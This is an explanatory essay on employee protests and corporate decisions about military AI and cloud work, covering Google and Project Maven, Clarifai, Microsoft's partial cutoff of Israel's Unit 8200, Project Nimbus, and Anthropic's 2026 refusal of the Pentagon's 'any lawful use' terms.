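The scarcity of AI skills probably mattered as well. Belfield quotes a New York Times estimate that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A company competing for such people has to consider that some might never apply, and one of the employees who left told Gizmodo they could no longer recommend Google in good faith. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine of Google's cloud engineers had refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's and which Google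 needed for sensitive government contracts. Their refusal concerned future contracts more than Maven, but it gave managers a reason to doubt that they could fulfil those contracts.

Staff pressure therefore very probably caused the withdrawal, mostly through the publicity it created. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also attributes the decision to internal protest. Separating the effect of the letter from that of the resignations would require a record of the executives' discussions, and nobody has published one.

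### The AI Principles

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* reproduced their four exclusions. Google would not pursue "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". It also ruled out surveillance tools that gather or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms", and any technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

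This promise was much narrower than the one the letter had asked for. On the same day, Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would not support AI for weaponized systems but would otherwise do everything it could for the government, the military and veterans.

It isn't clear that the principles would have excluded Maven. The software's immediate purpose was to save analysts' time, and an injury would come only after several human decisions. An objector could reply that the video was collected to improve air strikes. Google's executives would decide such cases, and they also had revenue to protect. Liz Fong-Jones, an employee who left in late 2018, said that "the foxes are guarding the henhouse". The quotation is from a New York Times article by Cade Metz, reposted in *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* (Low, 2019).

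In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement, which was consistent with the principles because Google would be renting out computing power, not supplying AI. In July The Intercept (2019) reported that Gradient Ventures, a fund backed by Google, had invested in start-ups with military and police customers, including one that helped the Army analyse battlefield drone data. Some Google employees thought this got round the commitment. The principles restricted what Google built much more than what it hosted or financed. The company removed the weapons exclusion in February 2025.

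### Clarifai and Liz O'Sullivan

Clarifai made software that recognised objects in pictures, which businesses used to sort products or catch indecent images. Before Maven, its staff had discussed whether to sell to pornographers or to the military. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* cites three people who said the company had decided against both. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive, said he had never ruled out military work.

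The Pentagon hired Clarifai for Maven in 2017. About ten people worked on the project, at first in a windowless room with covered glass doors. Zeiler says he briefed them before they wrote any code. According to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, one of them told NPR that many in the room did not fully understand what the technology was for. Three former employees told Bloomberg much the same. After the work became public, Zeiler defended it in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) as a way to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. He added that the company had moved two employees to other projects when they asked to leave Maven.

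Clarifai's work on Maven had become public through Amy Liu, an Air Force captain who worked on the project at the company and complained to the Pentagon about a security breach. She was a whistleblower, but about the project's security rather than its purpose. According to SC Magazine, she said in a lawsuit that Russian operatives had hacked Clarifai and that the company fired her after she asked it to report the incident. Clarifai replied that an untargeted bot had reached one isolated research server but no data or code, and that it had told its customers voluntarily. Liu later declined an interview with Bloomberg because a settlement forbade it.

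Liz O'Sullivan objected to the purpose of the work. She had joined Clarifai in 2017, and her job included explaining its products to customers. On 16 January 2019 she sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter on behalf of a group of employees. They asked who the company's customers were, whether anyone would vet what those customers did, and whether Clarifai cared if they used its products to hurt people. O'Sullivan also asked Zeiler to sign a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. He had earlier promised to appoint somebody to oversee ethics, and O'Sullivan was to have been an ethics adviser, but the post was never created. About a week after the letter, Zeiler told a staff meeting that Clarifai was too small for ethics officers and that its technology would probably end up in autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day.

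She explained her reasons in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019). She thought a technology worker had no way to tell whether Maven would only count things, as the Pentagon said, or become the targeting system for autonomous drones. She saw a practical reason for generals to remove the human operator, since a remote pilot's video link can fail or be jammed by an enemy, and a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need one. She worried that such a drone might misidentify faces and would not detect that a person carrying a gun had been forced to carry it. She also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

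Zeiler argued that countries such as China were already developing these weapons. He said more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians and friendly troops, and that the target might be an empty weapons store or a bridge. The point about accuracy is serious, but it depends on commanders not using the better software to attack more often.

### Why the two companies acted differently

Clarifai needed the money more than Google did. Liu put Clarifai's contract at $7 million for six months, or roughly $70,000 for each of its hundred or so employees. Google's $15 million contract came to less than $200 per Alphabet employee. People familiar with Maven told Bloomberg that it was much larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals. Clarifai's sales had been slow in 2017, and one former employee called the project a lifeline, though Zeiler disputed the description. Losing the contract itself would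 have had a negligible effect on Google's finances, and the company mainly risked losing the business that might have followed.

The rate of resignations doesn't explain the difference. At least two people had already left Clarifai over its military focus. Including O'Sullivan, the company lost about three per cent of its staff, some 200 times the proportion that Google lost. But three people can't produce a petition with thousands of names, and newspapers are less likely to cover their departure.

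Bad publicity also did Clarifai less harm. Wired, NPR and The New York Times reported on the dispute, but the company sold mainly to other businesses, and most of the public had never heard of it. Standing by its contract may even have made Clarifai more attractive to Pentagon buyers. Sean Alger, who ran its government business, told Bloomberg that his chances would improve if Google left the market.

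By January 2019 Clarifai had also opened a Washington subsidiary for government work, with 11 staff. O'Sullivan objected to a strategy that her chief executive had defended in public, while Google's employees had exposed a small contract that their managers preferred to hide. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Google was the exception in giving way, as Metz reported that as many as 20 other companies had worked on Maven without doing so.

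O'Sullivan changed her mind about regulation. In the January letter, she had argued that it slows progress and that companies should be ethical enough to manage without it. By August she was telling Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, that technology executives had more power than their workers and that legislation and regulation were the best way to bring about change.

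### Maven without Google

According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the company left Maven in 2019, and the Maven team then kept using them while another firm maintained them. That firm was apparently Xnor.ai. GeekWire reported that Xnor.ai's work on Maven ended when Apple bought it in early 2020. Google's software therefore seems to have left the programme because of a business deal rather than the protest.

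Microsoft and Amazon also worked on Maven, but Palantir gained the most. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a platform that would display video, other data and the software's detections together. Palantir's prototype won and became Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

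Maven was first used to analyze video, but in 2020 an Army corps began testing it for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", meaning locations they might want to strike. It sent 70 on some days, and the record was 267. Every branch of the US armed forces now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who had commanded the corps, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

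Google's objectors were therefore right about where the programme was heading, although Palantir's platform is a different product from the detection software Google supplied. US forces used Maven, reportedly with Claude running inside it, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### The school in Minab

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

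Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

The public still does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed any information about it, or what the person who approved the strike saw and for how long. The reported causes could all be true at once. An old record that lists a school as a military building would mislead a human planner too, but software that uses the same record can repeat the mistake faster and may make an outdated entry look like a new finding. Palantir's statement does not settle the matter, because a program can work as designed and still pass on bad data.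 Amodei's ignorance is plausible because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model, but for the same reason he could not know how carefully anyone had checked this target.

### What Google's withdrawal changed

Google's withdrawal did little to slow Maven, though Kraus calls it a major setback. The programme's software reached more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest, and it kept Google's algorithms after the company withdrew.

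The dispute over Maven had a larger effect on Google's other military business. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud computing contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications it needed. Without those certifications, it might not have won the contract anyway.

The Center for Public Integrity found from internal documents and interviews that Pentagon officials were "reeling" from the loss and did not yet have a plan for winning over Silicon Valley. Metz reported in 2019 that the Pentagon was writing ethical principles for AI because it needed the industry's support. The Pentagon adopted a set of principles in February 2020. Soon after the controversy, the government exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. The project's budget is also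 classified. The protest may have contributed to this secrecy.

One member of the Maven team thinks Google's staff did real harm. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and he wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. An Air Force investigation partly supports his claim. It found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the missile was launched, and software might have flagged the child. But the investigators also blamed confirmation bias. The crew had watched a man load containers into a car for hours and took him for a bomber, and a program that labels cars and people would not have corrected that belief. The absence of such software in 2021 is also hard to attribute to Google, because other companies had been working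 on Maven all along.

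## Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military: leaks, dismissals and a partial withdrawal

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud services it sold to Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after journalists reported that a military intelligence unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Google sells cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military, under a contract called Project Nimbus, and has kept the contract through several years of protest. Both companies dismissed employees who protested. Most of this work is hosting, but it becomes part of a weapon when an army uses the stored data to decide whom to arrest or bomb.

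### What Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The article was a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

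The project belonged to Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021. Six years earlier he had been an intelligence officer during a wave of stabbings and car attacks, many by Palestinian teenagers unknown to the security services. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but not those of a whole population. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers, some of them former members of the unit, then built a separate area of Azure for it. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

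An archive of everyone's calls lets an officer who starts to suspect a man today listen to what he said last year, before anyone had a reason to record him. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. But an officer can also decide on an arrest first and look for the grounds afterwards. One who had served in the West Bank said this happened, and that the archive was where they "find the excuse". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the material to plan air strikes in Gaza. That claim rests on anonymous testimony, while documents also support the account of the storage.

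Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Its spokesperson said the work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The spokesperson also said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source replied that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of room for audio files. Both accounts may be true if the subsidiary didn't pass on what it guessed. After publication, the Israeli army said Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of what it sells.

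### Two reviews with different results

The ministry buys from Microsoft on ordinary commercial terms. These include an acceptable use policy and an AI code of conduct, which require human oversight and forbid uses that harm people or affect them unlawfully. In May 2025, before the investigation appeared, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken these terms or used the technology to harm people in Gaza. The company added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in government clouds run by other companies.

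The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, so they depended on what the employees told them. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) argues that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". It also cites the Guardian's estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, about as much as ten people working full time for a year. That much support goes beyond renting out storage, and someone at Microsoft probably had a fair idea of what the units needed.

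Nine days after the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited customers from storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft regards a customer's content as private. Microsoft's own records can still show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it runs, because a cloud company bills by use and has to track these things.

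On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions. Smith presented the decision as a way to ensure that nobody used Microsoft's services for mass surveillance, but did not say that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, and that Covington's factual findings had not changed when the firm finished its work.

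Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and helps protect Israeli networks from attack. According to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft cut off its access. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the Guardian.

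### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft employees had been protesting against these contracts for more than a year. On 15 May 2024 a group of them launched the No Azure for Apartheid campaign with the organisation No Tech for Apartheid, which also opposes Nimbus. Their petition asked Microsoft to end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government and to protect pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising on the company's internal platforms.

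Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, two members of the campaign, that October after they invited all employees to a walkout, vigil, speeches and fundraiser at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), a memo by lawyers at the US labour board, describes the events with the names blacked out. Microsoft's security staff told the organisers to move to public land nearby because they had advertised the event to outsiders, lacked permission and had an outside sponsor. The organisers went ahead on the campus, with loudspeakers and a large crowd. Microsoft dismissed both by phone that evening for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions. They told the Associated Press, whose report Newsday carried, that the event was like the charity drives Microsoft lets employees run.

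The board's lawyers concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the vigil was about Gaza, not working conditions. They also found too little evidence that Microsoft's stated reasons were a pretext. One of the two employees had been emailing senior managers about the war since 2023 and had helped to launch the petition. Microsoft had disciplined that employee over two comments it considered offensive, but not for the petition. Its managers seem to have tolerated written criticism but not an event they had forbidden. That tolerance was little comfort to the campaigners, because managers had been able to ignore the written criticism.

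The protests became more disruptive in 2025. In May an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, shouting at him to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians". In August employees, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Later that month protesters including Nasr occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed two employees who, it said in a statement in HR Grapevine (2025), "refused to leave a colleague's office after repeated requests". The New Arab reported that about a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested by the end of September.

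Microsoft has since opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company's technology is being used or developed in breach of its policies. An engineer can use it to report a suspicion that a customer is storing intercepted calls, but it doesn't cover the objection that Microsoft should not sell to an army at war, because such a sale breaks no policy.

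The September decision did not satisfy the campaign's organisers, who were still asking Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military a year after the encampment. In mid-2026 a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and reminded colleagues that they had built Microsoft's technology, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

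### Project Nimbus and its terms

Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021. It runs for an initial seven years and gives Israeli ministries and the military access to cloud computing and AI. Google has said the contract covers work on its commercial cloud by ministries that "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Those terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. Google has also said that Nimbus is not directed at classified or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

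The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) casts doubt on both statements. According to an overview on the Israeli government's procurement site, "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the companies' standard ones, and the government may use any service in the catalogue. A Google lawyer had warned executives in December 2020 that if the company won the contract, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that the government could then change the terms unilaterally. The adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they keep any of the usual prohibitions. Google responded that it had been very clear about which terms govern Nimbus.

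More details came out in October 2025, when the Guardian obtained documents from Israel's finance ministry. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may not break its own laws, infringe copyright or resell the technology, but the documents describe few other limits. The officials who drafted the contract anticipated that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw, and wrote it to make withdrawing expensive.

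They also prepared for foreign court orders. If a court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a small payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Former US prosecutors told the Guardian that this could violate a gag order. Google said it was false to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and Amazon said it had no processes for getting round its confidentiality obligations. Neither would say whether it had ever sent such a payment.

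Google acknowledged before signing the contract that it would be unable to oversee how Israel used its tools, according to an internal assessment from early 2021 obtained by The Intercept. In the same assessment, Google estimated that a dedicated data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

### The 2024 sit-ins

The Google employees who protested against Nimbus relied mostly on published facts about the contract. TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* gives their three main reasons: the finance ministry had stated in 2021 that the defence ministry would use Nimbus, its services probably included powerful AI, and Google seemed unable to monitor what Israel did with them. TIME added that there was no evidence linking Google's or Amazon's technology to the killing of civilians. The employees were objecting to a risk they had no means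 of investigating.

On 16 April 2024 some of them staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google called the police and continued with the contract. Over the following days it dismissed more than 50 people, according to a group representing the workers. Google said the protesters had stopped colleagues from working and refused to leave. It said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

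In a later dispute in London, an AI engineer at Google DeepMind handed out flyers asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?" and urged them to join a union. He says the company forced him out in September 2025 by treating him as having resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal over protests*, which excerpts a Guardian report. He has brought a legal claim, and Google DeepMind disputes his account.

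### A complaint about a broken promise

In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the attached documents. In July 2024 someone with an Israeli army email address had asked Google's cloud support staff to help Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint calls an army contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had gone away by itself.

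Google's original AI Principles were still in force at the time. Google had repeated the principles' promises on weapons and surveillance in its SEC filings, so the complaint alleges that it misled investors. The former employee had to show only that Google had done something it had told investors it would not do, not that the war was unjust or that Nimbus was wrong.

Google replied that its staff had answered a routine question, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. Google lists object tracking on a related video service as free for the first 1,000 minutes and 15 cents a minute after that. At those rates, $200 would pay for about 39 hours of footage, enough for an army to test the software but not to run its drone surveillance. Still, the AI Principles had no exemption for small accounts, and customers often test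 a product before they buy much of it. The complaint is weaker where it links the footage to Gaza, because it cites no specific evidence.

The SEC does not comment on complaints and does not have to investigate them. Google had dropped the promises six months before the employee filed, so even a successful complaint would concern only what the company did before then. Staff can no longer cite those promises to try to stop new projects.

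### Why Microsoft withdrew and Google did not

One explanation is that Microsoft had evidence of a breach. Managers who end a lawful contract on moral grounds have to overrule their own commercial judgment and can expect demands to drop other controversial customers, whereas cutting off a customer for breaking the terms of sale is routine. Smith justified the decision as enforcing Microsoft's terms. He wrote that the company had refused to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians in every country for more than two decades, and he took no position on the war.

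The timing supports this explanation. A year of petitions and protests led to a review that found nothing wrong, whereas Microsoft cut the services off 50 days after the August story. The Associated Press, the Guardian and +972 had all reported on the Israeli army's use of Azure earlier in 2025, so press coverage alone had not been enough. Microsoft said the August report was different because it contained "additional and precise allegations". The scope of the decision also fits, since Microsoft disabled the services connected with the alleged surveillance and kept contracts that the campaigners opposed just as strongly.

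The journalists depended on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources who included people from Microsoft. IHRB therefore separates journalism from whistleblowing too sharply when it concludes that journalism and legal review caused Microsoft to act, and that criticism or whistleblowing by its staff did not. But Smith also thanked the Guardian for information from sources outside the company, which Microsoft could not have obtained without looking at its customer's files, so some of the decisive sources were probably Israeli intelligence officers. The encampment and the occupation of Smith's office came after Microsoft had ordered the second review, so they cannot have caused it, but they may have made managers keener to be seen acting on the result.

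Evidence of a breach allowed Microsoft to act but did not oblige it to. The company writes its own terms and decides when to enforce them, so it must also have had a motive to enforce them in this case.

European law is the most convincing candidate. The recordings were in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts of military data in Ireland. EU data protection rules allow fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations. For Microsoft that would be about $11 billion, many times what it hoped to earn from Unit 8200. A fine of that size was never likely, but Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that lawsuits in Europe could force cloud companies to restrict their services. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act against Microsoft, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data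 protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports.

Concern about European law may also have influenced what Microsoft did next. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that investigators from headquarters went to Israel in the spring of 2026 to examine how the subsidiary dealt with the defence ministry. The subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left in May, as did several managers responsible for governance. Microsoft then put the subsidiary under its French office instead of its regional office in Dubai. Globes' sources said the local managers had not been open with headquarters, and that Microsoft feared legal trouble in Europe. The company said only that Haimovich was "stepping down", and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026).

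Investors probably mattered less. In July 2025, 60 of them asked Microsoft to review how it checked for misuse of its AI, but their shares were worth $80 million in a company valued at nearly $4 trillion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a far larger shareholder, backed a vote on human rights risks only in December, after the cut-off. Its support may have added to the pressure for the management changes in 2026.

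European law and the breach of terms can both explain Microsoft's partial withdrawal. The legal risk gave Microsoft a motive, and the terms gave it a way to act without accusing its customer of war crimes or accepting the campaign's demands.

Comparing Microsoft with Google can't separate the two, because the companies differed in both respects. Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators, and reportedly gave up the right to suspend service. Google also had more money at stake, and no leak has yet shown it hosting anything like Unit 8200's archive. If one did, Google would have to choose between leaving the service running and paying a penalty for enforcing its own rules, a choice Microsoft did not face.

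Disclosing a breach can therefore achieve what a petition cannot, but only if the contract still restricts how the customer uses the service and lets the supplier enforce those restrictions. Customers can avoid such contracts. Google and Amazon reportedly won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to give up control. By May 2026, according to Globes, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to those two companies, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as office software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

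## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude models for every lawful purpose. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using them. At Google and Microsoft, employees had pressed managers to give up military work. Anthropic's managers, by contrast, wanted to keep the work but refused to allow two uses, and the government responded with many forms of pressure.

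### What four companies agreed to in July 2025

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed in July 2025 contracts with the Pentagon to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The contracts also set up an exchange of information, although in public they looked much like software purchases. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief officials on present and future models, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk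 through an imagined crisis.

The companies were also to forecast the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said such forecasts tend to dwell on speculative risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

The contracts aimed partly to refine the models for fields including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that this casts doubt on the firm limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The term "autonomous systems" is too broad to settle the matter, since it covers self-driving supply trucks as well as drones that pick targets, and Anthropic's policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare throughout. But the companies had agreed to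 advise the military as well as supply it.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for giving the Pentagon's three million staff access to AI models. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract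 for AI services.

Hegseth's reason was speed. He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model do what people intend. He wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He also told managers to design systems that let them quickly replace one supplier's component with another's.

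"Any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit, though it sounds modest because it does not require a company to help anyone break the law. This matters most where the law is permissive or unclear. Government lawyers then decide what the law allows, often in secret, and Congress or a later administration can loosen the rules without asking the company that signed the contract.

### The two red lines

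Amodei negotiated by email from December to early March with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei explained the first refusal with an example. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and analysts have time to piece together the lives of only a small number of people, but a language model could do this for everyone. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

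The second refusal was about reliability. A model that misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred can still help an analyst who checks its work, but if it controls a weapon that fires without anyone checking, each mistake may become an attack. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and that the necessary safeguards did not exist.

Anthropic's limits were narrow. The surveillance rule protected Americans, and Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so an American agency that stored a foreign population's phone calls, as Unit 8200 did with Palestinians', would not obviously break it. Amodei also did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He thought they might "prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer. He listed operational planning and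 cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, so Anthropic's position would have done little to satisfy an employee who opposed all military work.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that an elected government, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Officers answer to the president and Congress, and a company that makes artillery shells does not choose the targets. Amodei conceded much of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

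Officials also worried that Anthropic's restrictions could cause delays in an emergency. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to respond. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation in a conversation with another software supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the record does not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

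Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This objection is serious because an army that has built its planning around a model can't easily replace it during a war.

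The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". In the same post, quoted by Common Dreams, he complained that "leftists in the media" were peddling a fake story.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. If Parnell was thinking of wiretaps and Amodei of purchased data, Parnell could honestly call mass surveillance illegal while Amodei honestly called some of it legal. The phrase "without human involvement" is just as ambiguous, since a commander's decision to deploy a weapon can count as human judgment under the Pentagon's directive.

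If the Pentagon did not want these uses, it could have accepted a contract that ruled them out. It objected to the precedent and to giving a supplier a legal say in what counts as "mass" surveillance. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the clauses it was fighting for, but they could still have mattered. An official told to do something the contract forbids has a reason to refuse, and a company that learns of a breach from a leak has grounds to act, as Microsoft did in 2025. The Pentagon offered new wording that week, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

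### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about the model being insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. His own deadline for putting that wording into contracts was more than four months later.

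That Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors build ventilators. Used against Anthropic, it would have required the company to keep supplying the Pentagon on terms it had rejected.

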